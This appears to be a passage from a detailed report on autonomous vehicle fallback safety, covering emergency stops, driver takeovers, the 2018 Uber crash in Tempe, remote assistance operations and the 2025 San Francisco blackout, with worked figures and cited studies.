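김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports an argument from Chinese media that stopping can be the right response for one car but endanger a city when dozens of cars stop together. If 100 cars each stood for two hours on the elevated road in the table above, the expected number of collisions would be 2.4, compared with 0.024 for a single car.

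Rescue also gets slower when many cars stop at once. Promising rescue within five minutes may be realistic when one car breaks down, but if 20 crews each need 15 minutes to reach and clear a car, they need 75 minutes to clear 100 cars, and longer if the stopped cars have caused traffic jams. Each car's stop is therefore riskier when the others stop too. An analysis that treats every car separately would miss this, much as multiplying the failure rates of two channels ignores their common causes of failure.

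### The incidents in *When Stopping Fails*

Most research on MRMs concerns how to reach a stop. Tandon and colleagues studied how the stopped vehicle then affects other people. They compiled a table of 11 entries from news reports, a California legislative hearing and filings by San Francisco's transport authorities, and sorted them by whether the weakness was in perception, planning or control.

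Several entries describe harm that crash statistics would not count:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.
- San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that held up buses, light rail and streetcars.
- During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
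- In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting, until first responders moved the car by hand.

The last case shows a risk that is missing from the comparison of the two roads. A stopped car can delay an ambulance even if no one hits it, and this delay can happen on a quiet street as easily as on a fast one.

The table cannot show how common these problems are because it has no figures for miles driven or for stops that went well. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing, some describe a recurring complaint rather than one event, and one concerns a delivery robot. At least four involve a vehicle that moved when it should have stayed put or kept away, such as a car that drove off from police during a traffic stop. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, which they attribute to inconsistent reporting by companies and public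 bodies. They hope it is representative, but this is doubtful because the cases became public when something had gone wrong.

The paper also describes the Cruise collision inconsistently. The table records that the car dragged a pedestrian, but the text attributes the additional harm to a sudden stop. The difference matters for the paper's argument because the dragging began when the car left its stopped position, which makes the collision evidence against pulling over blindly rather than against stopping.

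The paper proposes that cars should cooperate with the people around them instead of only stopping. The cars would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", read digital notices of roadworks, and get more help from remote staff. Tandon and colleagues did not test these ideas themselves, but they cite a system that, under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures, recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. They note that nobody knows how well it would work in smoke or bad weather, and that a car would also have to judge whether the person giving orders has any authority.

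These proposals would help most when the car's systems are working but it cannot interpret the situation. In Austin, a car that could recognize an instruction to move forward might have cleared the way for the ambulance. Remote help would have been little use in Wuhan if the connection really was down, and a car whose computer has failed cannot respond to gestures. For those failures, the car needs a better stopping place that it can reach without help.

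### Does a stop have to meet a risk limit?

The definition of a minimal risk condition sets no limit on the risk that remains. Read literally, it covers a car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, as long as stopping was safer than driving on. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily took a similar view of the stops in Wuhan, suggesting that a self-check had probably triggered them and that stopping was a deliberate way to keep the cars safe.

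Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who separated the attainable stop from the expected one, has spent four years pushing for a "floor" under the definition of minimal risk condition in SAE J3016. He explains his proposal in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after Waymo cars stopped in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco. He uses human drivers as the standard. If a car that needs remote help simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably classify it as Level 3 instead of Level 4.

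The main argument for a minimum standard is that designers otherwise have little reason to do better. Tandon and colleagues add that the concept of a minimal risk condition relies on surrounding traffic being able to adapt to a stationary car, which it is least able to do on fast roads and at emergency scenes.

There are also good arguments against strictly defining an acceptable stop. A car whose steering has failed may have no better option than to stop in its lane, regardless of the definition. A strict limit on every stop could even lead a damaged car to keep driving in search of a place that qualifies. The Cruise car did something similar when it left a position where it should have stayed.

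Applying the limit to the design rather than to each stop would resolve much of the disagreement. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 emergency stops a year and 10% of them last two hours in a fast lane. At the rate in the table, those 100 stops would cause an average of 2.4 collisions a year. A regulator could require the company to reduce the share to 1%, which would lower the average to 0.24, while still allowing a car to stop in a lane when it has no other option. The company would have to count its stops by location and duration, and stops with a shared cause, like those in Wuhan, would need a separate limit.

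Smith's comparison with a human driver is easier to apply than a numerical limit because nobody has to agree on a number. It also clearly implies that a working car that loses its connection should at least be able to reach the roadside, since a human driver does not need a network to steer. According to 凤凰网科技, China's draft mandatory standard similarly requires the onboard system to handle a lost connection itself.

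## Handing control to a driver or safety operator on board

A person in the driver's seat can often avoid a stop by taking over and driving on. A Level 3 system issues a takeover request when it reaches a limit. The driver of a Level 2 car, or the safety operator in a robotaxi under test, also has to notice failures that the system does not detect.

### From warning to stable driving

In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study of a Level 3 car, drivers could read a text on a side screen while the car drove. When the car met a situation it could not manage, it displayed an alert on that screen and played a voice prompt. The driver then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the steering wheel or push a button. A complete takeover involves more than that:

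1. The driver notices the warning and drops any other activity.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what the problem is.
4. Hands go to the wheel and a foot goes to the pedals.
5. The driver brakes or steers, and brings the car to a steady speed and position.

The steps overlap, and a driver's hands can be on the wheel well before the driver understands the scene.

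*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count the first input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a movement of the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. Takeover time therefore ends when step 5 begins. Some researchers measure only until the driver's hands touch the wheel, so published times are not always comparable.

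The time budget is how long the car would take, at its current speed and in its current lane, to travel from the point of the takeover request to the limit of what the system can handle. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in 10 seconds. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond uses 98 of those metres and has 263 left for the manoeuvre. With a budget of 7 seconds, the same driver has 155 metres left but needs 163 to stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s².

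A system can give drivers a long time to take over only if it knows in advance that it will reach a limit. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, a 2021 simulator study, drivers had 45 seconds when the automated stretch of road was about to end, but 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of sensors. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulated car in which people could sleep with the seat reclined. The car raised the seat, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds before it stopped.

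### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025 and found no takeover time that applies to all situations. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which the average time was 2.72 seconds but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in another analysis they cite, which covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' drivers may have been faster because they were already watching the road.

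Average takeover times also don't show that a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study in which takeovers without time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. That experiment found no clear effect of age, but in another, where drivers were reading when the request came, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61. The standard deviation among the older readers was 1.84 seconds, so one who was two standard deviations slower than average would need 8 seconds to begin taking over, which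 is longer than the 7-second budget researchers commonly test.

Drivers also respond more slowly when they are given more time. In one study, they responded after 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to take over, and after 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Researchers recommend allowing between 5 and 15 seconds. From these recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a buffer of 6 seconds, so most of the time allowed is for what happens after the driver's first input.

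One proposal is for cars to predict how long each driver needs to take over and give that much warning. This would help slow drivers if the car can make the prediction and detect the problem early enough. However, a driver who gets a very early request and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm.

### Why a fast takeover can still be poor

Takeover time does not measure how well the driver brakes or steers. Suppose two drivers travelling at 130 km/h each receive a takeover request 7 seconds before they would reach a stationary obstacle. One brakes after 1 second, gently, at 2 m/s², and hits the obstacle at 75 km/h. The other brakes after 2 seconds at 4 m/s² and stops about 18 metres short of the obstacle.

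Urgency makes drivers take over faster but often less well. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time to take over tend to overreact, and that some have little awareness of the situation even with 7 seconds to take over. They also cite evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between scenarios. Reaching for the wheel may be mostly a reflex, so detecting hands on the wheel is not enough to establish that the driver is ready.

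The type of hazard can affect a takeover more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared simulator takeovers for an unexpected pedestrian with takeovers for a crash scene on the road ahead. The manoeuvre lasted about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 for the crash, and drivers' speed and braking varied more with the pedestrian. Having a conversation or doing a memory task did not significantly change the duration. Both tasks leave the eyes free, so the result may not hold for reading or watching a video.

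### Takeovers in everyday driving

Drivers in simulators know that they will soon have to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants practised for ten minutes and then completed nine takeovers, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. The researchers had told them to drop their memory task as soon as they received a request. A commuter, by contrast, might go for weeks without needing to take over in an emergency.

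Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads, using 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They excluded takeovers in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. Many Level 2 takeovers begin without a request, so Wang and Zhou could not measure takeover time as simulator researchers do, and instead measured how the gap to the vehicle ahead changed.

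In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Conflicts typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

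Time to collision can keep falling after a driver starts to brake, even if the driver reacted promptly and the braking is helping. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s² relative to the car in front (10²/40). Building up that much braking takes a moment. A study that took measurements only until the driver first touched the brake pedal would miss the most dangerous part of many takeovers. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should support the driver during this period.

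They also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers individually. In 323, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the logged data, appeared in it late or did not match it. The recordings do not show which component was responsible, but some of these drivers may have been correcting a silent failure.

### Experiments on silent failures

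Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulated Level 2 car. The hazards included a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out and a construction zone. Three of the six hazards were visible from the start, and three were hidden at first, for example behind a parked vehicle. Half the participants drove in daylight and half at night.

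The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events the researchers analysed (about 15%). The odds of a takeover were roughly 15 times lower at night than by day, and 9 times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. They also intervened about 0.6 seconds later at night.

Real drivers would probably miss more than 15%. The participants had practised a silent failure beforehand and then faced six in one session, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They were also aged 23 to 42 and familiar with driver assistance. The researchers also counted any steering input above 10 degrees, or any press of the brake pedal beyond 10%, as a success and skipped the rest of the event, so some of the inputs they counted might not have prevented a collision.

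The researchers also tested displays projected onto the view of the road. One drew boxes around the objects that the system had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a clue that something was wrong. Another showed the car's planned path, and a third combined the two. Drivers who saw only the boxes scored higher on an awareness questionnaire than drivers with no display. The combined display raised trust the most, by about 21 points on a scale where the average score was 46, but did not significantly raise awareness, which is worrying for a car that can fail without alerting the driver. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although the boxes may have helped indirectly by improving awareness.

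Other experiments involve steering. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which lane-keeping failed without alerting the driver, and drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies such failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Its experiment covered a wide range of these times, partly because people who face the same few failures repeatedly get better at handling them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car overtakes without detecting a motorcyclist and hits them unless the driver intervenes.

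### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo SUV that was driving itself at about 70 km/h (44 mph), with one safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

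| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other" again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back its response for one second |
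| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph) |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Based on the police's estimate of the car's braking ability, full braking at that moment would have stopped it in about 21 metres, roughly the distance it had left.

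According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television show, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

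Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators per car. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video.

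### Bainbridge's argument and the limits of vigilance

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this kind of problem 35 years before the crash, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

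Operators can lose the skills they need for a takeover when automation does the work. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Rarely used knowledge also becomes harder to recall. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Because operators get less practice as automation improves, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

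The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the situation. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants manually came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has to decide with very little information. A driver with 7 seconds to take over is in a similar position, though a road is easier to take in at a glance than a chemical plant.

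Skill loss may be a smaller problem in cars today, because most people who use driver assistance still drive manually too. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automation rely on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations will not have. Drivers who have used automation since they passed their test could also lack these skills.

Bainbridge argued against relying on people to monitor automation partly because experiments from around 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

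According to the NTSB's review of later research, people are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The review cites evidence of complacency in industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

The half-hour limit does not explain the Tempe crash, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She seems to have stopped thinking she had to watch the road, rather than grown tired from watching it. Shorter shifts would help against fatigue but might do little to prevent this kind of inattention.

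### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring systems try to detect inattention before it causes problems. Azimi and colleagues explain that cameras can follow a driver's gaze, head position and facial expression, while other sensors record steering and pedal use. Researchers also measure heart rate, sweating and brain activity, which can reveal tiredness or mental strain in someone who looks alert. Liang and colleagues compare signals for predicting takeover time and rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated. They describe gaze cameras as a strong predictor of delayed responses but an emerging method, sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks the view of the driver's face.

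After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that monitored operators in real time. If an operator looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB said the second operator and the monitoring began to address the oversight failures, but it did not measure their effect.

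The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact. An alert after 3 seconds would have left her at most about 2 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake hard, which might have been too late to avoid Herzberg. Monitoring would probably have helped more by catching her habit earlier in the trip, or in the weeks before, when a supervisor could have taken her off the road.

Good evidence shows that driver monitoring can detect when a driver is looking away, and some evidence shows that it can predict a slow response. The evidence that it prevents crashes is much weaker, because neither the NTSB's investigation nor the simulator studies compared crash rates with and without it. A gaze camera also cannot detect whether a driver facing the road has noticed a pedestrian.

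### Should people supervise automation at all?

The NTSB regards human operators as a layer of safety, and criticised Uber for removing one. The experiments give this view some support. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, drivers responded to about 85% of silent failures, all of which would otherwise have led to a collision. Drivers on real roads also intervene in dangerous situations that the automation has not resolved. Removing the driver from a system that still makes such mistakes would be reckless.

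Critics of partial automation argue that a task should be either wholly human or wholly automated, because a person who is only partly involved will not be ready to take over. Bainbridge took a less strict view and wanted computers to help people who stay in control. But she argued that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build a system without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Many road emergencies develop that quickly, whereas a pilot at cruising altitude often has longer to respond.

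An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its driver catches 90% of them, which leaves one uncaught mistake per 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the mistakes ten times rarer. The driver now almost never sees one, so he pays less attention and catches only 30%. That leaves 0.7 uncaught mistakes per 10,000 hours, only 30% fewer than before. The driver is still useful, because without one the rate would be 1 per 10,000 hours. But a manufacturer that still assumed a 90% catch rate would expect only a seventh of the uncaught mistakes that actually occur.

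Having a driver on board can even reduce safety if designers use it as a reason to leave out other protection, as Uber did when it relied on the operator instead of emergency braking. Having the person drive and the machine intervene, as with the standard Volvo's emergency braking, avoids much of the problem. The person stays involved and in practice, and boredom does not affect the machine's monitoring for rare emergencies.

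That arrangement cannot replace safety operators in test cars, because a company has to let its software drive to find out how well it drives. But companies can make the operator's task easier by having two people share the work, as Uber did before the cut and again after the crash, and by keeping emergency braking on while they watch.

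## Remote operators who assist or drive from a distance

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel gets human help over a mobile network. One remote operator can serve many cars, which is much cheaper than putting a safety operator in each. But the remote operator sees the road only through the car's sensors, with a slight delay, and may be busy with another car when a request arrives.

### From the car's question to its next move

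*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle's software processes the operator's input. The software still does the driving when it receives input from a remote assistant, but not when the input comes from a remote driver. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, allows only assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

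Waymo (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The car cannot tell which lane the cones close. It sends a question and stays in control while it waits.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed the certification for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
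4. The agent indicates which lane is closed. For harder problems, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path around an obstacle.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and follows, postpones or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

In a letter to the US Senate, Waymo said the average time between a car's request for help and a remote agent's advice is "a matter of seconds". It added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. One of Waymo's videos shows a car waiting to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

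### What seven companies told the US Senate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote operators to seven companies. The table draws on their replies and on his office's analysis of them, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | No figure |
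| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | No figure |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Half the agents work in the Philippines, and a more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 agents on duty. The low number is good evidence that nobody is secretly driving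 the cars remotely, but it does not show that 70 agents are enough when unusually many cars need help.

Unlike the others in the table, Tesla lets its operators take direct control when every other kind of help has failed, so that a badly placed car need not wait for someone to come and move it. The car must be stationary or nearly so when they take over, and the software first checks the quality of the connection. Crashes at low speed are less violent but still possible. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed four more crash reports with NHTSA, including one formally classed as a remote operator collision.

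All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its software has got better at driving around these obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

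The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey mentioned in its original questions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two numbers may measure different things, since a remote operator can advise a car without its software being disengaged.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate, and says the senator is working on a bill that would set standards for where remote operators work, how they qualify and how much delay is acceptable. The bill would also require companies to report on their remote operations. Outsiders cannot work out how close remote operators are to being overloaded without knowing how often they receive requests for help.

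### Delay, a limited view and workload

Markey's office cites 2019 research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car doing 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, before the operator has begun to react. At Tesla's 10 mph limit it travels 1.3 metres, and this shorter distance is a good reason for the limit.

Nobody has established a comparable threshold for remote assistance. Markey's office seems to overstate the risk when it treats the differences between companies as serious and singles out Waymo's overseas agents for their slower connection. The extra 100 milliseconds each way add a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes several seconds, and the car does not rely on the agent to avoid a collision. The length of the whole exchange is the bigger concern, because a pedestrian can walk 7 metres in five seconds, and an answer that was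 right when the agent looked may be wrong when the car acts on it. The car therefore has to check the road again before it moves.

A remote assistant's view is also limited, and it varies between companies. Zoox's staff can hear the audio the vehicle picks up, while Motional's see only the outside of the car and have no sound from the cabin. Unlike the Uber operator in Tempe, who was already sitting in the car she was supposed to watch, a remote assistant starts without context and may have been helping a car in another city ten seconds earlier. Boredom is probably less of a problem for remote assistants than having to understand an unfamiliar junction in a few seconds. The companies have not published how often their assistants misread a scene.

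Evidence on workload is just as thin. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla's work 7.5 hours. May Mobility's have just under seven hours of active work per shift, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Each company describes its fatigue programme, but none gives error rates by hour of shift or number of requests handled, so it's impossible to tell whether the 12-hour shifts are a problem. Waymo scores its agents on both correctness and handling time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman worries about time pressure, among other things. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he imagines a tired, badly paid assistant who presses "proceed" because a call-centre timer is running down.

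### When the car accepts bad advice

Every company assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice, but Waymo's cars have followed bad advice at least twice. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. According to Koopman, another Waymo ran a red light in January 2024 on a remote operator's incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

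The software's veto works best when the car's own sensors provide good evidence. If an agent suggests a path and the lidar detects a cyclist in it, the software can reject the path. The veto is weakest when the car most needs a person, such as when the software can't determine whether a light is red, because it then has little basis for overruling the agent's answer. A second agent could check such answers, but this would double the number of answers the staff have to give.

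A car can also fail to wait for advice it needs. Koopman points out that a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco sent a crash alert to its remote centre, then started to pull over without waiting for a reply while a woman was still underneath it.

### If the connection drops

Aurora wrote that an unanswered request for help should not make its trucks unsafe, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. This is much better than stopping in a fast lane, as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan, but it works only if the software can still drive where the car is. It may not be able to if the car requested help because it cannot handle a construction site.

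*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it in. Halfway through, the link fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the software that would have to take over was not designed for the site, so nobody can predict what the car will do.

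The usual remedies for an unreliable connection are weak. Companies can map network coverage and install several modems, but they do not control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Braking when the connection fails is also risky. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a remotely driven car that braked in a straight line on an urban road was likely to be hit from behind, even when it braked no harder than a human driver would. If two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 50 km/h and both brake equally hard, the second hits the first unless its driver reacts within 1.1 seconds.

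Brettin and colleagues propose that a company may use remote operation, whether for assistance or driving, only where the vehicle could still reach a minimal risk condition without the link. They suggest an onboard system dedicated to bringing the car to a suitable stop. Under this rule, a car that can follow a coned lane slowly and stop in it could accept a remote driver there, even if it could not have found its own way through. If the lane crossed a railway line, the car would also have to be able to clear the tracks by itself.

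Under this rule, safety no longer depends on a perfect connection. But the rule prevents remote operators from taking a car to places its own software cannot handle, which is one of the main reasons for wanting remote driving. The stopping system also has to work where the main software has failed. Stopping is easier than finishing the trip, but the proposal rests on reasoning and a worked example, and the researchers do not report testing such a system on a vehicle.

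Existing rules partly address the loss of the remote link. A British standard, BSI Flex 1886, requires remotely operated vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the link fails, and warns that stopping in a straight line is often not low-risk. Germany's new regulation on remote driving also requires such a manoeuvre but does not specify its design in detail.

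### A queue of cars waiting for answers

Even with a working link, a car can get no answer because all the agents are busy. Waymo does not publish its request rate, so the figures here are assumptions. If 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, agents receive 50 requests a minute. If each answer takes one minute, 70 agents can handle 70 requests a minute. When requests arrive at random, only about one in 200 has to wait.

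Now suppose requests double to 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait 300/70 ≈ 4.3 minutes. The same happens if the number of requests stays normal but each one takes twice as long to answer:

| | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
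| Normal | 50 | 70 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Twice the requests | 100 | 70 | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| Answers take two minutes | 50 | 35 | 150 | 4.3 minutes |
| Both | 100 | 35 | 650 | 18.6 minutes |

A big event is likely to cause both, since the scenes that lead more cars to request help also take longer to understand. The queue also continues after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 50 a minute after the ten-minute surge in the second row, the agents can answer only 20 more requests a minute than arrive, so they need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

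Real queues can be shorter or longer than this one. Cars that resolve their own questions leave the queue, but a car waiting in a junction blocks others, which may then ask for help too. Not every agent can answer every question, so the queue for difficult problems may be longer than the average.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and many got through, but others stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of the junction. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

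Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may request a "confirmation check" before it crosses at a dark traffic signal. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. During a power outage one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, creating a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

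The crossings alone don't easily explain a backlog. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings over five hours and asked for a one-minute answer every time, they would add about 23 requests a minute. With the 50 in the example, that makes 73 a minute, barely more than 70 agents can handle, and Waymo says its cars ask only occasionally. The requests must have been heavily bunched, taken much longer than a minute, or come largely from cars that did not get across. Waymo may also have had fewer agents on duty in December.

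Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote centres. Waymo did not mention this in its account. The company later repeated its explanation at a city hearing, so the backlog was probably real, but lost connections could have made it worse.

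Bryant Walker Smith, in his essay for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each request separately.

#### Delayed emergency services

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two cars.

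SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios reports that Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city. The higher figure may include some cars more than once, or Axios's may be too low.

Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately. The company paused its service that evening, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon.

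#### The city hearing

When city supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. A car blocking a fire engine and the firefighter trying to report it were therefore waiting on the same overloaded operation. City officials said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

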